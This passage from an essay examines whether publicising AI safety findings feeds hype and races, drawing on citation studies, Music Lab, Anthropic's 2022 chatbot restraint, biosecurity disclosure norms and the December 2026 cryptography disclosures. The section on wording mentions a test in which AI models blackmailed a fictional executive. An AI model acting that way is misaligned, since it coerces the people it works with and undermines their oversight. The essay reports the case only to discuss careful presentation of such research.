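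Papers that lost the race received 21% fewer citations over five years than the winners, or 44% of each pair's total. They were also about 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals, and they got fewer downloads, news mentions and tweets. Most of the citation gap came from the difference in journals, since it shrank to about 4% when Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journal.

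A paper that comes second by a few months therefore loses some attention but far from all of it. If the winner had never published, scientists would soon have heard about the structure from another team they were willing to listen to, which supports a large discount on the attention credited to the winner. But only one project in 20 had a rival that close. The others may have had rivals who were further behind or had not yet started, so at least 5% of projects were replaceable. Replacing the others might have taken years.

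Scientists also overestimate how likely their rivals are to beat them. Hill and Stein asked 822 authors in the field how likely another team was to beat them between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average guess was 27%, but the true figure was about 3%, according to the archive's records. If AI researchers make the same mistake, they will tend to overestimate how soon somebody else would have published their result, and so too readily excuse publishing it themselves.

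A laboratory's reputation considerably affected its share of citations. When a high-reputation laboratory published before a relatively unknown one, it received 65% of the two papers' citations. When the unknown laboratory published first, it received only 46%. This agrees with the peer-review experiment that used a Nobel laureate's name.

These are shares of the attention, but the replaceability argument depends on the total. The citations an unknown winner missed may have gone to the famous runner-up. If so, the field learned of the discovery just as well, and only the credit went elsewhere. The loss of attention would be greater where the unknown team had no famous rival about to publish the same result, but a study of races can't measure that.

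The protein papers also came without warnings. GPT-2 is a better example of an alarming presentation that nobody else supplied. Nvidia soon matched the technical achievement but didn't attract comparable headlines. That doesn't show whether another company would eventually have caused a similar scare.

Teams that lost the race after collecting their data but before submitting a structure to the archive took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost later. They used the time to add more structures and to write more about what the protein does. A publication can thus move a rival's work to a neighbouring question, even when it adds nobody to the field.

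### Hit songs in eight parallel worlds

The ideal way to find out what would have happened without a particular burst of attention would be to rerun history. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a website popular with teenagers. Visitors who listened to a song had to rate it from one to five stars and could then download it.

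Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands, and the researchers used their choices as a measure of each song's quality. The others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers assigned this second group at random to eight "worlds". Every world started with no downloads, and visitors saw only the counts from their own. Any difference between the eight sets of hits was therefore due to chance and to people copying one another.

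Popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, in all eight worlds than among the visitors who chose independently. Which songs succeeded varied from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity, which made other people's choices more noticeable. Success then became more unequal and harder to predict.

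Salganik and Watts (2009) found much the same with participants whose demographics and tastes differed from those of the first group. Another follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the popularity counts so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. An exaggerated report that everyone is rushing into a subject could work the same way, if people deciding what to work on behave at all like teenagers choosing free music. They have much more at stake and more time to think, so the effect is probably weaker. But Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger outside their experiment, where marketing and the press play a part.

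The experiment gives some support to both sides of the argument about replaceability. Every world had its hits, so if one song had been missing, another would presumably have taken its place. That fits the view that AI was bound to have a breakthrough with the public around 2022. But early luck strongly influenced which of the decent songs became hits, and in AI it may matter which company has the hit and whether the public first sees the technology as a threat or a toy.

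The published results give each song's share of the downloads. They do not establish whether seeing other people's choices made visitors download more music overall, which is the closest equivalent to whether publicity enlarges the AI field or only moves people around within it.

### The chatbot Anthropic held back in 2022

Anthropic's first version of Claude is the best-documented case of a laboratory holding something back to avoid attracting attention. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the company, which then had about 50 people, finished training the model in the summer of 2022, and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, kept it for internal testing because he worried about starting a race. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) dates the training to the spring, and explains that the company generally avoids publishing capabilities work and tries to be thoughtful about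 demonstrations. Perrigo reports that OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months after Amodei's decision.

The race began anyway. Amodei told Perrigo he suspected he had done the right thing, but that "it's not totally clear-cut." In a 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, he said that "probably the world gained a few months", and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI as a result. The effect of restraint is usually discounted in this way. If a competitor will do the same thing in three months, holding back delays it by only three months.

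OpenAI seems to have known about Anthropic's project before it released ChatGPT. According to a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah, OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. When they heard rumours of the project in mid-November 2022, Altman told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One of the four people who described this recalled, "we got to ship this in two weeks". ChatGPT came out on 30 November.

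If that account is right, Anthropic's decision delayed the boom by about three months compared with releasing Claude at the end of the summer, but the rumour then brought ChatGPT forward by more than three. Claude could hurry a rival even though nobody outside the industry had seen it, much as Flyorov inferred secret research from the missing physics papers of the early 1940s. Complete secrecy might have delayed the boom until the following spring, though the word "considered" is weak evidence of a plan, and OpenAI might have launched earlier for some other reason.

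OpenAI had other reasons to release ChatGPT. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to concentrate on tools for particular fields. It changed its mind in November, when those tools had failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion were making AI suddenly popular. Both reports can be true, and someone at OpenAI may not have known which reason mattered most to Altman. The Forbes report is better evidence that something else could have drawn the attention, because the public was already excited about image generators and a good chatbot would have found an audience whoever released it.

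It is much harder to guess whether that audience would have been as large. Altman announced ChatGPT as an early demo with many limitations. "None of us were that enamored by it," Greg Brockman told Forbes. John Schulman, who worked on it, expected a following but nothing like the popularity it reached, according to recollections that Willison quotes from MIT Technology Review. It had a million users within five days. People who worked on these models every day did not expect this, so some suspicion is due to any confident claim about whether Claude would have caused the same frenzy if a little-known start-up had released it three months before ChatGPT.

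The arithmetic leaves out one advantage of withholding, which Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. A laboratory can publish withheld work later but can't take back what it has published. Anthropic kept this option open in 2022, but it had much less to gain from waiting once ChatGPT was out, and it released Claude in March 2023. The delay had a lasting benefit for the company, because many people in AI safety took the decision as evidence that it meant what it said. Perrigo adds that ChatGPT alerted regulators to the risks Amodei had worried about for years. If Anthropic's restraint delayed the investment by a few months, it presumably delayed regulators' attention by about as much.

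### Taking attention and money away from rivals

On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, Altman wrote to OpenAI's board that he would like to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it soon, before Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, or somebody else did. He said that a release of this kind discourages others from releasing similar models and "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) reproduces the email, which became evidence in Musk's lawsuit.

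Altman was assuming that interest in a given kind of model is limited and that whoever arrives first takes most of it. If he was right, a release might reduce the number of companies in a race even as it attracted publicity. This is the strongest form of the idea that publicity only moves interest around. Competition was also a practical concern for OpenAI's leaders that month. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) describes messages in which Altman thought the company now had enough leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back competitors, and Brockman planned to put a similar condition to one potential investor.

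ChatGPT did not make it harder for rivals to raise money. Perrigo describes a frenzy of investment after its release, and by 2024 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion from investors including Amazon and Google. The model in Altman's email would have been free for anybody to run, giving away what a start-up would have hoped to sell. ChatGPT was a popular product that only one company could supply, so it showed investors that there was a market and left room in it for others. The same amount of attention could therefore reduce or increase rivals' funding, depending on what the company releases.

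In the 2015 email, Altman thought that nobody could stop AI. In the 2022 email, he thought that OpenAI could affect which competitors got money. These views are compatible, because AI as a whole may be close to inevitable even if the number and identity of the companies building it are not. People who call a warning or a release replaceable usually mean that AI as a whole would arrive anyway. Wasil and colleagues expect withholding to change the date of AGI very little, but they think that limiting hype and the number of serious competitors could make the race less frantic. A laboratory with 20 rivals just behind it has more reason to cut corners than one with two. Their paper reviews the literature and makes proposals, but it does not measure how much hype adds to the number of rivals.

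### How much faster extra people make things go

More research time does not produce a proportional increase in progress. In a forum discussion after ChatGPT's release, one participant estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about capabilities spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. The participant reasoned that 10% more people working directly on capabilities would probably speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers crowd one another and progress depends heavily on computing power, and that safety work would add less because it isn't aimed at speeding up progress. The participant called this a rough argument and thought people should look at the facts in each case.

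These figures make the extra people in the invented example look less important. The 2,160 months equal 36 people working for all five years. In a field of 3,600, that is 1% more people and perhaps 0.3% more speed, so five years of progress would arrive about five days sooner. The 414 months would save about a day. In a field of 360, the same 36 people would add 10% to the workforce, and five years of progress would arrive nearly two months sooner. The participant's rate may not hold in a field that small, because computing power is less likely to be the limit there. Still, the difference in field size helps explain why warnings about superintelligence could matter so much around 2010, and why one more warning now might matter much less.

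Others in the discussion thought the estimate was too low. One replied that safety researchers had produced some of the most valuable ideas, such as training models on people's judgements of their answers, which helped make ChatGPT possible. The first participant answered that clever ideas mattered less than spending money on larger models, and that safety-minded people had sped up AI mainly by showing that larger models work, especially at OpenAI with GPT-3. They had done this on purpose, not as an accident of safety research.

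The same participant treated hype differently. The participant thought ChatGPT caused so much of it because OpenAI let anyone use the model for free, at the company's expense. It wasn't obvious that OpenAI had set out to create hype, but the company evidently wasn't worried about doing so. The participant thought critics should object when a laboratory deliberately generates hype to its own advantage, but not to safety research that happens to make products more useful. Giving up that research would slow AI very little and sacrifice a great deal. As an example of good behaviour, the participant cited Anthropic, which had kept a similar chatbot for research even though it believed that demonstrations would help it raise money.

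That distinction seems sound, although the Reuters account weakens the example. A safety paper that attracts a few dozen researchers adds a fraction of a percent to a large field, whereas a product that persuades investors to spend billions on computers affects what the participant thought limited progress.

Another participant was wary of taking the worry about publicity too far. Any discussion of catastrophic risk could draw attention and investment to AI, so applying the worry strictly would mean telling nobody about the danger, which the participant considered self-defeating. When Christiano hears the most extreme worries about new recruits, media attention or a popular product, he often feels that the supposed causes add up to far more than 100% of the variation in how fast AI advances. Anyone who blames one cause for most of the acceleration must be discounting the others.

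### Progress borrowed from later

Christiano, whose case for disclosure rested partly on this point, also argued that slower progress later would offset part of any speed-up, because improving AI agents today uses up easy improvements that others would have made when investment rose. In 2023 he guessed that speeding AI up by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, and he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days.

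He also thought that a day later was worth about twice as much as a day now, because researchers would by then have more powerful systems to study and governments would be paying more attention. Writing r for the share of a day that comes back and v for how much more a later day is worth, the net gain for each day of speed-up is:

net gain = r × v − 1

If r is 0.5 and v is 2, the speed-up does no net harm. With the same v, the world loses a full day if r is 0 and gains 0.8 of a day if r is 0.9. Small changes in these two guesses can turn a harm into a benefit, and Christiano said he was ambivalent about the net effect. He thought that deliberately speeding up agents to improve safety would be a poor use of time.

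Christiano had heard the opposite argument, that an early speed-up creates momentum that causes a further one later, and he didn't think the question was straightforward. Music Lab and the way DeepMind led to OpenAI are some reason to take momentum seriously. But those cases concern people's interest, while his argument concerns the supply of easy improvements, and interest can keep growing while improvements get harder to find. Slower progress later may offset some of the gain from an early wave of attention, and how much depends on whether new people and money arrive faster than the easy improvements run out.

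The guess of half a day also depended on conditions in 2023. Christiano chose agents because companies were then spending billions on larger models and, in his view, comparatively little on agents. He noted that if every part of AI sped up by a day, no slowdown would follow to offset it, so the offset must be larger than average in neglected areas and smaller in well-funded ones. Agents are no longer neglected, so the offset for a warning about them today would probably be smaller than he estimated. He put computing hardware at the far end of the scale, with an offset well below zero, because more and better chips also speed up later work. When publicity attracts researchers to a neglected problem, slower progress later may therefore offset much of the gain, but publicity that leads to investment in chip factories and data centres probably speeds up later progress too.

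## Ways of publishing safety results without adding to hype

Authors decide how strongly to word a safety result, which details to publish and who hears about it first, though they can't control what investors or rivals do with it. The best evidence about wording comes from health news. Much of the thinking about what to leave out comes from biology, where laboratories argued over dangerous papers long before AI companies did. In December 2026, two AI companies faced most of these choices within a single week.

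### The wording of the claim

Scientists often blame journalists for hype. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, a 2014 study in the medical journal BMJ by Cardiff University psychologist Petroc Sumner and colleagues, investigated where hype starts. It compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the journal papers behind them and 668 news stories about the same research. It counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

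| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the release did | News stories that contained it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers stronger than the paper's | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A cause claimed from a mere correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from research on animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

In one observational study, journalists seldom exaggerated findings that university press releases had described accurately. There was also little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage. However, some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate, so accurate releases may not be what kept the news accurate.

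Rachel Adams, Sumner and colleagues ran a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), with 312 press releases from nine press offices at universities, journals and research funders. For some releases, the researchers suggested a headline and main claim no stronger than the evidence. For others, they suggested an explicit caveat about whether the study could show a cause. Some releases got both suggestions, and 89 got neither.

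Some releases did not use the wording they were assigned, which weakened the comparison. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had assigned a release to cautious wording, and 52% when they had not. When they grouped releases by the wording actually used, the figures were 60% and 32%. This much larger difference no longer comes from random assignment, so it may partly reflect other differences between careful and careless press officers.

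Caution did not reduce coverage, as 55% of releases in both groups got into the news. Assigning a caveat made little difference either (53% against 56%), and releases that actually contained one got into the news more often than those that didn't (66% against 52%). This is reassuring for anyone who fears that an honest headline will be ignored. However, the trial covered health stories, and these figures don't measure how prominent the coverage was.

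When a press release stated a caveat separately from its main claim, only about 20% of the resulting news stories included the caveat. An author who wants readers to know about a limitation should therefore put it in the main claim, where a journalist can't remove it without changing the claim.

Treating an artificial test as if it were real use is the AI equivalent of applying animal results to people. Anthropic included many caveats in its blackmail study, but many headline writers left them out. A post titled "AI models blackmailed a fictional executive when a test left them no better option" would have been harder to turn into a general rule about AI. METR's decision not to colour its chart by company had a similar effect, because copies of the chart also lacked the company colours. AI companies have less excuse than university scientists for careless wording, since they usually write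 and publish their own announcements.

### What to leave out

Lewis and colleagues propose that biologists disclose information in whatever way gives defenders the greatest advantage over attackers, instead of treating publication as a choice between openness and secrecy, as they often have. That means asking who would use a result, and for what, before deciding how much of it to publish.

Lewis and colleagues suggest treating a result as more dangerous if it adds a lot to what is already public, and as most dangerous if it supplies the hardest missing piece of a larger puzzle. It is also more dangerous if it makes up for something attackers lack, such as money or skill, or if the technique it relies on is about to become cheap. When authors can't tell how dangerous a result is, Lewis and colleagues usually favour caution, because underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating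 it.

The worst possible outcome of publishing also matters. In 2013, the discoverers of a botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence. They thought the worst plausible outcome was a new weapon of terror, and that at least limited disclosure was probably better. For the mousepox experiment, the worst outcome was a vaccine-resistant smallpox that could threaten civilisation. A wish to "raise the alarm" is a good reason to publish in either case, but publishing needs a stronger justification in the second.

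Authors have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They can share details only with people whose identity they have checked. They can avoid pointing out a misuse that a reader might work out alone, or leave out the practical know-how that makes an experiment work. They can also write in jargon that mainly professionals understand, though this probably offers less protection now that anybody can ask a chatbot to explain a paper. Lewis and colleagues admitted in 2018 that all such measures have costs and may not last.

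Horsepox, a relative of smallpox, is the clearest case of publicity adding harm when the science is already known. A team assembled the virus from commercially available DNA fragments and published the method in 2018. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) pointed out that specialists already knew this was possible, because they had seen others assemble far larger genomes. But most people would not have connected those projects with dangerous viruses, and news articles about horsepox spelled out the connection in detail, which is an example of what Bostrom called an attention hazard.

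Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the horsepox team could have got the same benefits more safely. It could have published evidence that horsepox worked as a vaccine without mentioning where the virus came from, and someone could have shown that the method worked by assembling a virus of similar size with no deadly relative. Esvelt also left the citations out of one paragraph of his own article because, he explained, each link to public but dangerous information makes it slightly easier to find.

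Esvelt was also drawing attention to the danger, but he attached a specific request to his warning: that DNA suppliers screen every order for dangerous sequences. About 20% of the market did no screening. He estimated that governments could make screened DNA much cheaper than unscreened DNA by spending about $500 million a year. Readers who took his warning seriously had something useful to do, which was not always true when American officials warned in the 1990s that germ weapons were easy to make.

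The best time to consider the effects of publication is before the work begins. Once a paper exists, its authors want credit for it, and any dispute over publishing it draws attention to its contents. Esvelt suggested that outside experts should confidentially review plans to build certain viruses. Early review need not lead to secrecy. Before he and his colleagues described a way to spread engineered genes through wild populations, they consulted specialists, who agreed that the method would be hard to misuse because the genes spread slowly, are easy to detect and can be overwritten. They then published openly, partly because they believed people deserve a say in changes to shared ecosystems.

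### Guidance for AI researchers

The Partnership on AI, the industry body that had worked on publication norms with OpenAI after GPT-2, published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* in 2021. It recommended that researchers disclose more information in their papers and make it normal to discuss the possible consequences of their work. Research leaders should review possible consequences earlier in a project and commend people who identify bad ones. Conferences and journals should make engagement with consequences part of peer review and set up a separate process for papers that look risky.

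The advice to review early matches the biologists' recommendation. Commending people who find dangers is also sensible, because it rewards them for raising concerns inside an organisation, where there is no audience to impress. But none of the six recommendations covers press releases or headlines. In 2023 the Partnership followed these with guidance on deploying large models, which recommends more precautions as models become more capable and are released more openly.

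Newer rules deal more directly with what companies disclose. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to publish summaries of their risk reports where this helps to assess or reduce the largest risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, lets developers redact what they publish too, but they must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of material they removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. Under such a rule, readers of a heavily redacted report, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, would at least learn what kind of evidence is missing.

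The California law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. This appears to cover overstating the risk as well as understating it, so the law is one of the few rules that might apply to hype. However, it exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances, and most alarming announcements about AI would probably be exempt. The law also does nothing about accurate results published under frightening titles.

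STREAM, a reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is more practical for authors. It covers tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. Companies that follow it report how they set up the model, how people did on the same test, and how they got from the scores to their conclusion. Critics of the blackmail study wanted much the same information about its test. A standard like this makes it easier for specialists to catch exaggerated claims, but most readers will see only the headline.

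### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Cryptography keeps data secret and proves who sent it. Much of the cryptography that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Nobody has yet built a large quantum computer, but one could solve some of these problems, so the US standards agency NIST has approved replacements known as post-quantum standards. Organisations had been planning to switch to them over several years.

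*Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) describes two results that Anthropic released in July, both produced by Claude Mythos. One attacked a signature scheme called HAWK, and the other improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a common cipher. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack related to the new post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers judged that the attack did not threaten anything in use. None of these results put working systems at risk, so there was little reason to hold them back.

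The companies also had findings that did affect working systems, and hints about them got out first. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees, researchers who claimed to have seen the findings, and alarm among cryptographers. According to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026), some of the early talk seems to have come from misreading the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had written that the laboratories were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". Rumours also circulated that AI was close to settling P versus NP, a mathematical question with implications for encryption.

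On Wednesday 2 December the NSA, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, issued a joint statement with two other federal bodies. The agencies opened with American leadership and "the most significant and rapid technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution", and waited until the fifth paragraph to disclose that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They said these discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day the NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods.

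The two messages are compatible, because replacing cryptography takes years and it makes sense to hurry even if nobody can attack it today. But few readers could have worked that out from two announcements with such different tones, and *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile them. Many people also confused the undisclosed findings with the attack that Anthropic had published on Monday. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had to tell journalists that the two were "not in the same ballpark".

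### What the companies said and withheld

Anthropic and OpenAI issued their own statement on Saturday 5 December. They said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. OpenAI posted the same text with its own name first.

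The companies had told the US government before the public, and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm, and withheld their methods and the exact timelines of the discoveries. They didn't explain why they withheld the timelines, but a rival could use them to estimate the effort needed to repeat the work. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks. Both companies were moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

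By the biologists' test, most of this was well judged. The remedy is to switch to the post-quantum standards whichever algorithm is weak, so defenders could start without learning anything that would help an attacker. Software flaws are different, because a repair often shows an attacker where the flaw was. The companies still revealed that AI had found weaknesses in cryptography that is in use, which is an idea hazard. Bostrom would expect this to encourage other groups with strong models and good mathematicians. The companies may have had little choice, since the government had already disclosed it.

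The statement was also restrained compared with earlier announcements. The two companies stated the limits of the threat in the first paragraph, promoted no product, and did not invite readers to apply for jobs, which OpenAI had done when it announced GPT-2. But they could hardly avoid implying that their unreleased models were extraordinarily capable. They also wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs", which makes a warning about cryptography sound like a reason to stay ahead.

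Journalists seem to have reported the limits. CyberScoop's headline, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), consisted almost entirely of the reassurance. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, also used a calming phrase from the first paragraph. These are only two headlines, and reassurance was newsworthy after a frightening week, but they fit the finding that journalists follow the wording they are given.

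### How officials and markets reacted

Officials mostly tried to calm people down. A US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) that "the world is not ending" and that nobody needed to hoard food. The White House shared the companies' statement, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, praised cooperation between the companies and the government. Britain had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. On 3 December, Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and said that the public should not worry about bank accounts. He also told organisations that the existing deadlines, which require the most important systems to switch by the end of 2030, "aren't optional".

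Markets reacted mainly to the first warnings. Bitcoin, whose owners use cryptography to prove that coins are theirs, fell by almost 14% on 3 December before recovering some of the loss, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). Shares in cybersecurity firms soared. The companies' statement came two days after bitcoin's fall, so it cannot have caused it. Investors were also watching interest rates and other risks on 3 December, but the timing makes the encryption warning the most likely main cause.

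The reassurance had a much smaller effect. The Rupture Brief reports that bitcoin rose roughly 3% after the companies' statement, from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The statement did not mention whether the weaknesses affected elliptic curves, the kind of mathematics that bitcoin uses, so bitcoin's owners still didn't know whether the warning applied to them.

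The main drawback of vagueness is that people try to guess what is being withheld. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, complained about this in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) the day before the companies spoke. He described people piecing together "breadcrumbs" from insiders who might or might not know something. Filippo Valsorda, a respected programmer, inferred from the methods singled out in the NSA's guidance that the problem lay in a widely used type of elliptic curve, though nobody in a position to know had confirmed this. Like Flyorov with the missing physics papers, Valsorda was trying to learn about a secret from how others behaved.

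Soghoian feared that panic would lead to a rushed upgrade, which costs more than a planned one and can knock out important systems. He also worried about who knew the details, and suggested that the NSA might already have known of the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. He had no evidence of this, but a company that tells a government first does give it a secret it could use. The usual US process for deciding whether to reveal such flaws probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics itself.

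A few changes would have helped without requiring anyone to name an algorithm. The government and the companies could have spoken on the same day, in the same words, and explained why it made sense to hurry even though there was no immediate threat. Employees could have avoided hinting at the findings beforehand. The companies could also have published cryptographic hashes of their results, as Anthropic did for many of the software flaws that Mythos found, so that they could later prove what they had known. Whitehouse provided independent confirmation but could give no details.

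### The case for a loud warning

The most serious objection to this restraint is that warnings have to reach policymakers. Rival laboratories read technical papers but legislators don't, so a quietly published result may reach the people most able to misuse it and miss the people who could regulate it. In the H5N1 dispute, publicity helped bring several governments into talks within months. The member of Anthropic's team who wanted results "visceral enough to land with people" was making a reasonable point about how policymakers pay attention.

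The press-release trial partly answers this objection, since it suggests that authors can make a claim accurate and still publicise it widely. But the trial didn't measure whether accurate stories affected readers as strongly as exaggerated ones, and they probably affect them less. A headline is less frightening when it mentions that the company was fictional, for example. But readers are also less likely to feel cheated when they learn the details.

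How much publicity to seek depends on who needs to act.

| Aim | Practice that suits it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Get a particular flaw fixed | Tell the people who can fix it, and publish the details after the repair | Outsiders can't check the claim in the meantime |
| Get many organisations to change what they do | Publicise the instruction and leave out the method | People guess at what is missing |
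| Persuade a government to regulate | Brief officials, let an independent body test the claim, and publish its findings | Investors and rivals hear about it too |
| Help other safety researchers | Publish the methods in full without a press campaign | The public hardly notices |
| Inform the public about a general risk | Seek coverage, with the main limit in the headline | The author loses control of who responds, and how |

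Problems often arise when one announcement has several of these aims. OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement combined a scientific result, a warning and job openings, and most headlines were about the warning. Journalists would have been less likely to confuse the three if OpenAI had announced them separately. Staged release can also help by separating a model's announcement from its availability.

If a laboratory's test reveals nothing that a government, a customer or another researcher should act on, the result needs no publicity, and a press release will mostly attract people to the company. But news can leak even when a laboratory stays quiet. Anthropic said little about its first chatbot in 2022, but rumours reached OpenAI anyway, and in 2026 rumours about cryptography spread before either company was ready to speak. A laboratory that decides to wait should have an accurate statement prepared in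 case the news leaks.

Loud warnings also work better when they are uncommon. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes the mathematician Edoardo Persichetti, who was surprised by the NSA's warning and called it "quite rare". That rarity probably helped persuade people that the problem was serious before anyone had explained it.
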